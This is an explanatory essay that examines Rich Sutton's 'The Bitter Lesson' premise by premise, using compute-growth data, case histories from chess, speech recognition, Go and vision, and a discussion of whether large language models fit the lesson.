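# Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" and the claim that computing power drives AI progress

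## What the essay argues, premise by premise

*The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, argues that over some 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power have far outperformed methods with human knowledge built in. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers favoured the approach that lost. He helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from the results of its actions to favour those that lead to more reward, and he won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The essay's title has since become industry slang. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the investor Sonya Huang told Sutton that "bitter lesson pilled" may be the phrase she hears most in her meetings.

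Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Researchers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to train. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³, about 660,000 times as many. Search means using computation to try many possible moves or solutions and keep the best. Learning means adjusting a system from data or experience instead of writing its behaviour by hand. Built-in knowledge is what the designers know about a subject and put into the system directly, so that it doesn't have to learn it.

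In the 1970s many AI researchers would have disagreed with Sutton's thesis. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled that people used to call search and learning "weak" methods because they relied only on general principles, while "strong" methods drew on human knowledge. DENDRAL, a program that a Stanford team developed in the late 1960s, shows why strong methods looked so attractive. It worked out the structure of a molecule from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and weighs the fragments. A naive version generated every structure that fitted the chemical formula, predicted a spectrum for each and compared it with the real one, which became impractical for larger molecules. So the team asked chemists how they did it. The chemists looked for familiar patterns of peaks, each of which pointed to a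 particular group of atoms, and rules based on these patterns eliminated most of the candidates.

Allen Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the dispute between search and knowledge to 1965–1980. Newell, one of the field's founders, warned readers that he was a partisan. He recounts that some researchers came to believe intelligence consisted mainly of large amounts of specific expertise, and that by the mid-1970s people were announcing a paradigm shift. He doubted it, because the knowledge-based programs still used search except where the problems were very easy relative to the knowledge they had been given. He concluded that an intelligent system needs both to search through possible solutions and to look up knowledge that guides the search, and by 1980 he considered the issue moot.

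When compute is fixed, relying on expert knowledge is hard to fault. If each further step of lookahead multiplies the possibilities by ten, a hundredfold increase in compute allows only two more steps, so a team with one machine and a three-year grant has good reason to consult an expert, such as a chemist. Sutton asks what happens when the problem stays the same but computers keep getting more powerful.

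### The premises

Near the end of the essay Sutton numbers four historical observations. The opening paragraph contains two more claims that the argument cannot do without. Put together, and with some merging, the argument runs like this:

1. The cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially, so researchers will soon have far more compute than they have now.
2. Researchers build their own knowledge into AI systems, and this always helps in the short term.
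3. In the long run the gains from built-in knowledge level off, and the knowledge can even get in the way of further progress.
4. Work on built-in knowledge competes with work on methods that scale with compute.
5. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposing approach, which scales up search and learning.

Sutton concludes that designers should build in only "meta-methods", that is, methods for discovering things, and leave the discoveries to the system.

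Sutton supports premises 2, 3 and 5 with four case histories, on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Premise 4 is a different sort of claim, about what happens in practice. He grants in the essay that using knowledge and using compute "need not run counter to each other", and in the Sequoia Capital podcast he said that prior knowledge and learning ought to be friends. But he thinks they conflict in practice because time is limited and people grow attached to the approach they have invested in. When Patel asked why nobody could start from human knowledge and add the scalable methods later, Sutton answered that one always could, and that nothing in principle makes it bad, but that it has always turned out badly. He suggested that the psychology of researchers was the reason, but said he was speculating.

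The essay also contains a technical version of premise 4, which is that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it less able to use more compute. This version would hold even for researchers with unlimited time and no pride at stake. It is also easier to check, because one can give a program more compute and see whether it improves.

The conclusion goes further than the five premises. A record of plateaus is a reason to prefer scalable methods, but it is hardly a reason to build in only methods of discovery. Sutton has a separate argument for that restriction. He writes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so any simple notion of space, objects, other agents or symmetry that a designer supplies will not describe the world adequately. He adds that building our discoveries into a system makes it harder to see how discovering works. Sutton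 asserts the claim about complexity more than he argues for it, and someone could accept the whole historical argument and still want to give a robot a notion of solid objects.

### Whether compute keeps getting cheaper

*A Better Lesson*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared about a week after Sutton's essay. Most of its six objections concern the human design work Brooks saw hidden in the winning systems, but one is to premise 1. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, was slowing down. Brooks wrote that some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was moving from one year to twenty. He also pointed to the breakdown of Dennard scaling around 2006. Until then, smaller transistors had needed proportionally less power, so chips could get faster without running hotter. Afterward,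 better performance required more electricity. This was a practical concern for a robot builder like Brooks, who noted that a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for its computing, while a human brain needs 20.

Brooks was right about Moore's law in the strict sense. Jonathan Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, has data on processors' transistor counts through 2025 and describes the law as "definitely slowing". But Sutton's premise concerns the cost of a unit of computation, which can keep falling through better chip design even when transistors shrink more slowly. For AI chips it has kept falling. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the average dollar spent on them has bought about 49% more performance each year, a doubling every 1.7 years. The series is short, however, and price-performance was nearly flat through mid-2024 before it roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's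 Blackwell generation. Hardware prices can also rise. Hively (2026), in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, reported in November that the price of graphics processors, the type of chip on which most AI runs, had soared as memory grew scarce.

The more important reply to Brooks is that developers bought many more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5 times a year. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves growth of only about 1.4 times a year from cheaper computation, so on a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for nearly four fifths of the growth. The doubling time of a single chip matters much less to a developer who can connect hundreds of thousands of them, though this spending doesn't help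 a small robot that has to carry its own computer. Brooks's worry about electricity has held up better, since the largest AI data centres now approach a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes.

So premise 1 needs amending. Compute has grown even faster than Sutton's argument requires, but mostly because spending has risen, which limits how long the growth can last. A budget that multiplies by 3.5 every year is about 276,000 times larger after a decade, which no company or country could pay. Longer training runs, which have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, may stop adding to it sooner. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit that frontier models would reach around 2027 on current trends. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, and Epoch AI expects the overall trends to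 continue through 2030.

### How long a general method needs to catch up

A made-up example shows how much the argument depends on premise 1. Suppose a knowledge-based program performs as well as a general program with 100 times as much compute, and that extra compute no longer improves the knowledge-based program. The general program catches up once compute has grown a hundredfold. If compute multiplies by *g* each year, that takes log 100 / log *g* years. This is about 13 years if compute doubles every two years, and just under 3 years if it grows fivefold annually.

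The knowledge-based program might instead keep improving as compute grows. Let *C* be the compute available to both programs, as a multiple of what they had at the start. Suppose the knowledge-based program performs as well as a general program with 100 × *C*ᵃ times the starting compute, where *a* measures how well it turns extra compute into better performance. If *a* = 0, it gains nothing from extra compute, as above. If *a* = 1, the knowledge makes every unit of compute as effective as 100 units in the general program. The general program catches up when *C* = 100^(1/(1 − *a*)) if *a* is less than 1, but never catches up if *a* = 1.

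| Growth of compute | Years to catch up, *a* = 0 | Years to catch up, *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 20 years (the slowdown Brooks feared) | 133 | 266 | never |
| Doubling every 2 years | 13.3 | 26.6 | never |
| 49% a year (cheaper AI chips alone) | 11.5 | 23.1 | never |
| 5 times a year (frontier training since 2020) | 2.9 | 5.7 | never |

Faster growth in compute (down a column) only brings forward the date when the general program catches up. Whether it catches up at all depends on the exponent (across a row). If knowledge acts as a true multiplier, a general program with the same compute never catches up, and at fivefold annual growth it always trails by 2.9 years. The starting advantage matters surprisingly little, since raising it from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the wait at the plateau.

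Sutton's argument therefore depends on premises 3 and 4 far more than on cheap compute. It doesn't require a strict plateau, because the general method eventually wins for any exponent below 1. Even at *a* = 1, the general method can win if the people who build in knowledge are too busy or too committed to scale up their program, because the two programs then no longer have the same compute. But if knowledge multiplies the value of compute and its designers scale their program as eagerly as their rivals do, decades of exponential growth in compute are no reason to leave the knowledge out.

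The growth rate affects what an individual researcher should do. Sutton writes that massively more compute becomes available over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project". Over a three-year project, compute grows less than threefold if it doubles every two years, but 125-fold if it grows fivefold each year. A good piece of built-in knowledge will probably still be useful after the smaller increase.

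### Three claims under one name

People cite the bitter lesson for at least three different claims. One is the historical generalisation that, in AI so far, general methods that scale with compute have eventually beaten methods with built-in knowledge. Testing this claim requires looking at the record, including cases that Sutton did not choose. *The Bitter Lesson* gives four success stories and no count of the failures, which is thin support for a claim about a whole field. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised machine learning models, describes Sutton's argument as historical and criticises most of the debate over scale and structure, on both sides, for proceeding "by assertion and isolated demonstration".

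Another is advice to researchers. Sutton recently summarized the essay in a short post on X, which he paraphrased for Sequoia Capital as advice to avoid the distraction of human knowledge and concentrate on methods that will scale with computation. History supports this advice only if the next decades resemble the last ones and the researcher cares about the long run. A company that has to ship a product next spring can accept all of Sutton's premises and still build in human knowledge, because premise 2 gives it a reason to.

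Another claim is compute primacy, which holds that growth in compute is the main cause of AI progress. Epoch AI comes close to this view when it says of the drivers of AI progress that "the story is dominated by scale". A more extreme version holds that scale alone is enough. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a work on efficient machine learning, traces a popular belief that "Scale Is All You Need" to Sutton's essay. It rejects that belief but agrees that scale is essential.

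Some of Sutton's sentences do invite this reading, especially his claim that only the leveraging of computation matters in the long run. But leveraging computation takes a method, which somebody has to invent. In his own account of speech recognition, the breakthrough required both massive computation and "a means" of putting it to good use. He was blunter in the 2026 podcast, where he said "You need fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation. The essay doesn't estimate how much of the credit belongs to compute and how much to the algorithms. The historical generalisation could be true even if compute primacy is false, for instance if most progress came from inventing new general learning methods.

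Sutton does not treat the lesson as a law. In the 2025 interview, Patel asked him to imagine millions of AI researchers whose number grows along with compute. Expert labour would then no longer be scarce, and premise 4 would be much weaker, since work on built-in knowledge would not have to take researchers away from other work. Sutton first objected that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, had improved on its predecessor by doing without human knowledge, then dismissed the question. He said the bitter lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", a period of 70 years, and need not apply to the next 70.

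## Whether built-in knowledge really lost

The main objection to Sutton's history is that the winning systems still relied on human knowledge, but in a different part of the system. Brooks used the example of image labelling, where the winning convolutional networks begin with layers that people designed to recognise an object anywhere in the frame. People also chose the rest of the architecture and the training regime, and they encoded what they wanted the network to learn in massive sets of labelled pictures. Brooks called this "sleight of hand", since humans still had to supply the ingenuity. Shimon Whiteson, a reinforcement learning researcher at Oxford, replied to Sutton on Twitter that every successful system contains human knowledge, so the question is what knowledge to build in, when and how.

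Another complaint is about Sutton's choice of cases. In *The Next Decade in AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2020) points out that games, object classification and speech recognition are closed-ended, while common sense is open-ended. A Go program can play itself millions of times, with a clear result each time. Nobody can practise that way for the problem the Apollo 13 crew faced, fixing an air filter with whatever was on board. Marcus's other evidence is out of date. He showed that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, failed to say where your clothes are after you leave them at the dry cleaner's, but current models answer such questions easily. He was right, though, that Sutton drew his examples from problems with clear scores, where search and learning work most easily.

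The best reply to Brooks and Whiteson distinguishes knowledge of one subject from assumptions that hold across many. The rule that rooks belong on open files is knowledge of chess, while the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears in an image works for holiday photos and X-rays alike. Sutton objects to building in the chess knowledge but seems to accept the assumption about images, since he praises modern vision networks for using only convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". However, he also lists space and symmetries among the things designers should not build in, and convolution is an assumption about both.

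The reply can also become circular. If every built-in assumption that survives is called "general", no evidence could count against the lesson. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), the paper on DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, provides a usable test. It counts as domain knowledge whatever would have to be replaced before the program could learn a different game.

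### What the chess and speech winners contained

Sutton writes that massive, deep search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches during the match, but it judged those positions with an evaluation function that could detect about 8,000 features. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that the team created or tuned the large majority of the features and weights by hand. One table scored rooks according to which pawns and minor pieces stood in their way. It treated a pawn that might soon capture another pawn as half transparent, a refinement that the designers considered critical in the second game. Automated tools flagged features that needed more context and corrected some weights for the pawns that shelter a king. Grandmasters also prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions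 by hand.

Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996 with about 6,400 features in its evaluation function. The team decided its search was good enough and spent the vast majority of its time before the rematch on the evaluation function. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) writes that the priority was to fit as much chess knowledge as possible onto the chip, with speed second. But the team also more than doubled the number of chips, from 216 to 480, so the rematch result can't show which change mattered more.

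Deep Blue also avoided the usual conflict between knowledge and compute. In an ordinary chess program, each extra feature takes time to calculate, so the program searches fewer positions. Deep Blue's chips took a fixed time to evaluate a position however many features they checked. However, nobody could add a feature once the chips were made.

In the longer run Sutton was right about chess. The developers of Stockfish, the leading chess engine, removed the last of its handwritten evaluation in version 16.1, released in 2024, and now rely on neural networks to evaluate positions. Handwritten chess knowledge was on the winning side in 1997, and it took another 27 years to lose to learning.

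Sutton's speech example has a similar problem. In 1971 DARPA, the US defence research agency, began a five-year programme to build systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and less than 10% semantic error. *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, by Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon, reports that his university's Harpy and Hearsay-II systems performed best overall. Harpy had an error of 5% and ran about ten times faster than required.

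Harpy contained a great deal of human knowledge. Its designers built a single network from a grammar, the pronunciations of 1,011 words, and rules for how sounds change where words meet. Every path through the network was a permissible sentence. The program searched for the path that best matched the recording, keeping only the most promising candidates at each step. Sutton says that statistical methods based on hidden Markov models, which assign probabilities to sequences of sounds and words, beat knowledge-based methods. Harpy's predecessor, Dragon, used a hidden Markov model. According to the abstract of the thesis *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Harpy kept the idea of a network but dropped Dragon's transition probabilities.

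Statistical methods came to dominate speech recognition in the decades after the competition, but the 1970s results already gave Sutton some support. Dragon, which used one uniform method and searched every path, had an average sentence error of 51%, against 69% for the more elaborate Hearsay-I, but it ran 5 to 10 times slower. Harpy improved on both systems by adding knowledge to a method that already searched well. Reddy called the programme one of the few examples in AI where more knowledge had made a system faster as well as more accurate.

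### Go

AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, learned first from human expert games and used handcrafted features of the board. AlphaGo Zero began with random play and learned only from games against itself. Before each move, a tree search guided by a neural network explored possible continuations. The network then learned to predict both the moves the search selected and the winner of the game, which made the next round of search stronger.

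Silver and colleagues compared four versions. On the Elo scale they used, a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning.

| Version | Human games and handcrafted features | Hardware for play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

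AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, while using a twelfth as many TPUs (Google's AI chips) to play. The computation had moved from play into training. In its first three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts around 200 moves, that comes to 12 years of play on one machine.

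AlphaGo Master makes it harder to credit AlphaGo Zero's improvement over AlphaGo Lee to discarding human knowledge. Master used the same network design, learning algorithm and search as Zero, but it kept the handcrafted features and was first trained on human games. It still gained 1,119 of the 1,446 Elo points between Lee and Zero, so better general methods and more training account for most of the rise. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network, one of them borrowed from image recognition, each added around 600 points.

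The benefit of human knowledge did plateau, though, as Sutton describes. The self-taught AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict expert moves. This network always predicted human moves better than the self-taught player and was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours.

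As Marcus (2018) argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, AlphaGo Zero didn't learn Go entirely from scratch. Its designers had supplied tree search, convolution, the rules of Go and the fact that a rotated or reflected board is equivalent to the original. By the replacement test, the rules and symmetries count as knowledge of Go, but tree search doesn't, because it also works for chess. DeepMind later removed some of the Go knowledge. AlphaZero didn't use the board symmetries and still won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero. In 2019, MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength without a built-in simulator of the rules for its search.

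*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which still learned from self-play but put some knowledge of Go back in. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's method, after about 1.4 GPU-years of training, compared with about 74 for ELF. That is a roughly fiftyfold reduction, but the comparison alone doesn't show how much of it came from the added knowledge of Go.

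Most of the speedup did not come from Go-specific knowledge. Wu removed one component at a time and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength. Without the Go-specific inputs and some minor endgame shortcuts, it took 1.55 times as long. These inputs marked, for instance, which stones an opponent could capture in a "ladder", a forced sequence that can run across the whole board and that AlphaGo Zero learned only late in training. Training took 1.65 times as long when the network was not also trained to predict the final score and who would own each point, predictions that helped trace its errors to particular parts of the board. Together, these two changes cut training time by a factor of about 2.6. Four improvements that Wu considered independent of Go cut it by a factor of about 3.6, and he attributed some of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation.

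If compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 2.6 saves about seven months of waiting. For a hobbyist with one graphics card, it might determine whether the project is possible. In Wu's comparison runs, the score and ownership predictions were still helping at the end, when the program was near professional strength. These results fit a constant advantage better than a plateau, but the runs lasted only about two days, so they can't show whether the advantage is permanent.

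KataGo kept its hand-engineered inputs and was still the strongest publicly available Go system in 2022, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) treats KataGo as the closest precedent for training a chess program efficiently, but cautions that the value of its techniques depends on the game. One of these techniques, which Wu had classed as general, is to mix quick and thorough searches during self-play. A long game of Go gives the network only one noisy result, so finishing more games is especially useful. Chess may not reward the same mix, so even a method that contains no facts about Go can be tuned to it.

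### Vision

A convolutional network slides the same small filter over the whole image, so once it can detect an ear in one corner, it can detect one anywhere. Brooks predicted that making a network learn this would increase the computation required by "many orders of magnitude".

Google researchers soon tried something close to that. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut each picture into square patches and fed them to a transformer, the general-purpose architecture used for language models. Their Vision Transformer retained some built-in structure, because it processed every patch with the same weights, but it had to learn from data which patches were neighbours and how they related. Trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, it did worse than comparable convolutional networks. With 300 million pictures it did better, and it needed only a quarter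 to half as much compute to reach the same performance. Learning about position took far more pictures, but Brooks was wrong to predict that it would cause an explosion in computation.

Convolution's apparent plateau disappeared when DeepMind trained convolutional networks with comparable compute. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith et al., 2023) describes training them on about 4 billion labelled images, using up to 110,000 TPU core-hours. Their error kept falling predictably as compute grew, and the best network reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, about what Vision Transformers had achieved with similar compute. So the advantage of convolution faded as data grew, but the assumption didn't become a handicap. Part of the 2020 gap must have come from which convolutional networks were compared and how much training they got.

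Since then, large vision models have mostly been transformers, while convolution is still used where compute is scarce. In August 2025 Meta released DINOv3, whose largest model is a Vision Transformer with 7 billion parameters. Meta also used it to train smaller convolutional networks for devices with limited computing power. The large model learned from 1.7 billion images without human labels, which weakens another of Brooks's points, although people still chose the images and designed the training task.

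### Physical symmetry

Convolution's assumption is only roughly true of photographs, since the sky is usually at the top and objects get cut off at the edges. The laws of mechanics are a harder test of Sutton's claim because their symmetries are exact. If you rotate a whole scene, including the direction of gravity, the objects' later motion rotates with it. A network is equivariant when transforming its input transforms its output in the same way: *f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*) for every transformation *g* in the chosen group. Building in an exact symmetry rules out only wrong answers, so there is no obvious reason for it to limit how accurate the network can become. The network could still do worse than one without the symmetry if the constraint made it too slow or too awkward to train.

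*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of transformer on simulated scenes of 3 to 10 rigid objects falling and colliding. Given two moments in time, the networks had to predict the next. One kind was a standard transformer, and the other was as similar as possible but equivariant under rotations, reflections and shifts in space. The researchers varied training compute a thousandfold, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and tried several model sizes at each level of compute.

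The equivariant network's error was lower by a similar factor at every budget. Suppose the plain network's error falls as *C*⁻ᵇ, where *C* is compute, and the equivariant network's error is always *r* times smaller. The plain network then needs *r*^(1/*b*) times as much compute to match it, whatever the budget. This is the case *a* = 1 from the earlier example, so the plain network never catches up at the same budget.

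The result was different when the researchers limited the number of distinct examples. The equivariant network learned more from them, but the plain network could largely close the gap if it trained for long enough on randomly rotated, reflected and shifted copies of the same scenes. This method uses the same human knowledge of the symmetry but puts it in the training data instead of the architecture, much as Brooks had described.

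Extrapolating too far from these results is risky. The largest compute budget was about 30,000 times smaller than GPT-3's. The researchers also measured compute in theoretical operations, not training time. Two networks with the same operation count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten, partly because the equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently. If the slowdown exceeds the multiplier, the plain network wins in practice. This is Sutton's technical complaint about built-in knowledge, although better software could reduce the slowdown.

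The plain transformer also had human knowledge built in. In both networks, the designers restricted half of the attention heads to attending within a single object, and forced each object to move as a rigid whole. The rigidity constraint substantially improved performance in early tests. Sutton lists objects among the things not to build in, so even the "general" network in this comparison was not designed according to his rule.

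Later work on molecules has produced evidence for and against Sutton's view. Khang Ngo and Siamak Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry*, trained networks to predict the forces between atoms and found that error fell faster with added compute in equivariant designs than in others. It fell faster still in designs with richer geometric representations. Their results suggest that the advantage grows with scale, which counts more heavily against Sutton's argument than an advantage of a constant factor would.

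The same month, in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors*, Tobias Kreiman and colleagues (2025) gave an ordinary transformer only the atoms and their coordinates. With the same training compute, its errors in predicting energies and forces were competitive with those of a leading equivariant network. It also learned from the data to pay less attention to atoms that were farther apart, which designers of molecular networks usually build in.

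## Whether large language models follow the lesson

The architecture that learned, with little built-in structure, to label images and predict forces on atoms first became famous for its use in language. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict human-written text and then usually train further. Many people in the industry see LLMs as the bitter lesson's greatest success, but Sutton is much less sure. When Patel raised the question in 2025, Sutton called it interesting and gave an argument for each side.

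### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is the view that enlarging simple learning systems is enough, or nearly enough, to produce general intelligence. It is a prediction about what scale will achieve, while Sutton compares kinds of method, so either could be right without the other. If LLMs stopped improving and systems that learn from their own experience overtook them, the lesson would hold even though scaling LLMs had not been enough. The scaling hypothesis would be right, but the lesson would look doubtful, if LLMs reached general intelligence because they had absorbed so much human writing.

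The idea that computing power drives AI progress is older than Sutton's essay. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that a severe shortage of computing power was holding AI back. By 1998 he was arguing that AI programs improve about as fast as the computers available to researchers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, showed with measurements that the error of language models falls along a smooth curve as compute, model size and data grow. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 after GPT-3 appeared, the essayist Gwern Branwen went further and proposed that once researchers have an architecture that scales, simply training larger networks will produce increasingly sophisticated behaviour.

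A scaling law is a fitted formula for a model's error. The usual form for compute is

*L* = *E* + *k* × *C*⁻ᵇ

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and *k* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. *E* is the irreducible loss, the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue. More compute reduces only the second term.

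With an exponent of *b*, halving the reducible part of the loss takes 2^(1/*b*) times as much compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 on small transformers, which means about 1,700 times the compute for each halving. They also report an exponent of 0.154 from work at DeepMind by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), which gives a factor of about 90. If compute grows fivefold a year, a halving takes 4.6 years with the first exponent and 2.8 years with the second. The two groups used different text and different ways of splitting it into tokens, so neither exponent is universal.

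In Gundlach and colleagues' fit, a model trained with 10¹⁷ FLOPs gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 64. Extrapolating the curve to 1,700 times as much compute raises this to about 1 in 21, and the limit with unlimited compute is about 1 in 7. We can't tell from the formula whether a model at 1 in 21 can prove a theorem or book a flight, so believers in the scaling hypothesis must also assume that lower loss brings general ability. The curve also describes only one kind of method, so we can't use it to confirm Sutton's comparison between methods.

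Hoffmann and colleagues' main finding was that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion as compute increases, which makes human text more of a constraint. Kaplan's group had recommended using most additional compute for bigger models. For ten times the compute, their formula called for a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text, while Hoffmann's group called for about 3.2 times as much of each. If compute grows fivefold a year for five years, developers need about 9 times as much text under Kaplan's formula and about 56 times as much under Hoffmann's. Developers can reuse text, generate it or use compute in other ways, but the supply of human writing grows much more slowly.

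### Whether text counts as human knowledge

For decades, work on language relied heavily on symbolic methods, in which people wrote down grammars and meanings by hand. LLMs can be counted as a success for Sutton because they replaced these methods with one general objective, predicting the next token, and a great deal of compute. Sutton told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that this was an amazing and "totally unanticipated" scientific breakthrough.

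But the text LLMs train on consists of things people had already worked out. An LLM learns chemistry from chemists' descriptions of their results, without running an experiment. Sutton told Patel that LLMs use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

On a strict reading of the 2019 essay, LLMs count as a learning method, because designers don't write knowledge of subjects such as chemistry into them. Sutton has since widened his criticism to systems whose improvement depends on human input of any kind. The history of computer Go gives this wider view some support. AlphaGo learned from human games, which are data just as an LLM's training text is, and AlphaGo Zero played better without them.

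In the September 2025 interview, Sutton described how LLMs might turn out to be a "classic case of the bitter lesson". Adding more human knowledge makes them better, which feels good and encourages developers to continue. Then the supply of text would run short, and systems that get their data from experience, which has no such limit, would overtake them. This pattern matches the essay's account of short-term gains, a plateau and a breakthrough from elsewhere. But Sutton was using the lesson to predict the future of LLMs. Only the first stage had clearly happened by then, so LLMs could not yet serve as evidence for the lesson.

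Patel replied that most people who believe in LLMs also expect future compute to go mainly into learning from experience, but think imitation is a good place to start. A system that learns by reinforcement needs occasional successes to learn from. Suppose that solving a problem takes ten correct steps in a row, with 1,000 options at each step. A system that chooses at random will succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. If imitating human solutions has raised its chance of getting each step right to one half, it will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, which gives it some successes to learn from.

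Sutton answered that, in practice, starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly. He also objected in principle to calling imitation a starting point. Prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is true, he said, and text prediction provides no standard of truth for checking such a belief. The model learns what a person would say, but after it responds, it receives no feedback on whether it should have said something else.

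The objection in principle is weak once developers add a reward. A maths problem with a known answer provides the missing ground truth, and what the model learned from text becomes a first guess that training can correct. The historical objection is stronger, but most of the failures Sutton cites involved handwritten rules that the program couldn't revise, whereas further training can change anything an LLM learned from text. Go is the closest precedent, but self-play made it unusually easy to do without human knowledge in that game.

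Part of the disagreement concerns what intelligence is. Sutton said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language "a small veneer on the surface". He argued that no animal learns its basic skills from labelled examples, because nobody can show an infant which muscles to move. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that people could never have reasoned out skills such as hunting seals in the Arctic and had to imitate their elders. Sutton accepted this but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error. If he is right, LLMs have learned the last and easiest part of intelligence first. But that part also separates people from squirrels, and it may be most of what AI users want.

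The interview delighted Gary Marcus, who had always thought Sutton's essay overstated. In *Game over for pure LLMs*, Marcus wrote that Sutton now sounded exactly like him. Both think that predicting text is not enough and that AI needs models of the world, but they propose opposite remedies. Marcus wants more innate structure and symbolic methods, which Sutton warned against in the essay, while Sutton thinks LLMs already rely too much on human input.

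### Discovery and the proofs of 2026

Sutton made a more testable claim in June 2026 in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded speech for a meeting on AI in science and mathematics. He began with an old joke about a reviewer who finds a paper both novel and good, except that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He said that this describes generative AI, including LLMs, because its output is good when it follows the training data and novel when it follows the random choices made during generation, but never both at once.

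Sutton describes discovery as three steps: producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the best. Evolution, reinforcement learning and search all work this way. A model trained only by supervised learning, which means learning to reproduce given examples, can produce variations but cannot evaluate them when it runs. When a user asks for twenty pictures and picks one, the user does the evaluating, so the person and the model make the discovery together.

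Mathematics has since provided a severe test of the broad version of this claim. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October 2026, includes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. The same release disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. At the beginning of September, OpenAI had used an internal model to work on the million-dollar Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. It solved the problem with roughly 10,000 agents at a cost in the "millions of dollars", according to the Axios article *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed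 by credit controversy* (2026).

These results are plainly novel and good, but Sutton allowed that some systems built on LLMs could make discoveries. His list of systems capable of discovery included AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs on an LLM. He added that developers had augmented some language models in ways that made them more than generative AI. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* likewise took his target to be "ordinary" generative AI, which doesn't evaluate its own output. A broader claim that no system built on an LLM could make a discovery would have been wrong even when he spoke, because an OpenAI model had disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in geometry the month before.

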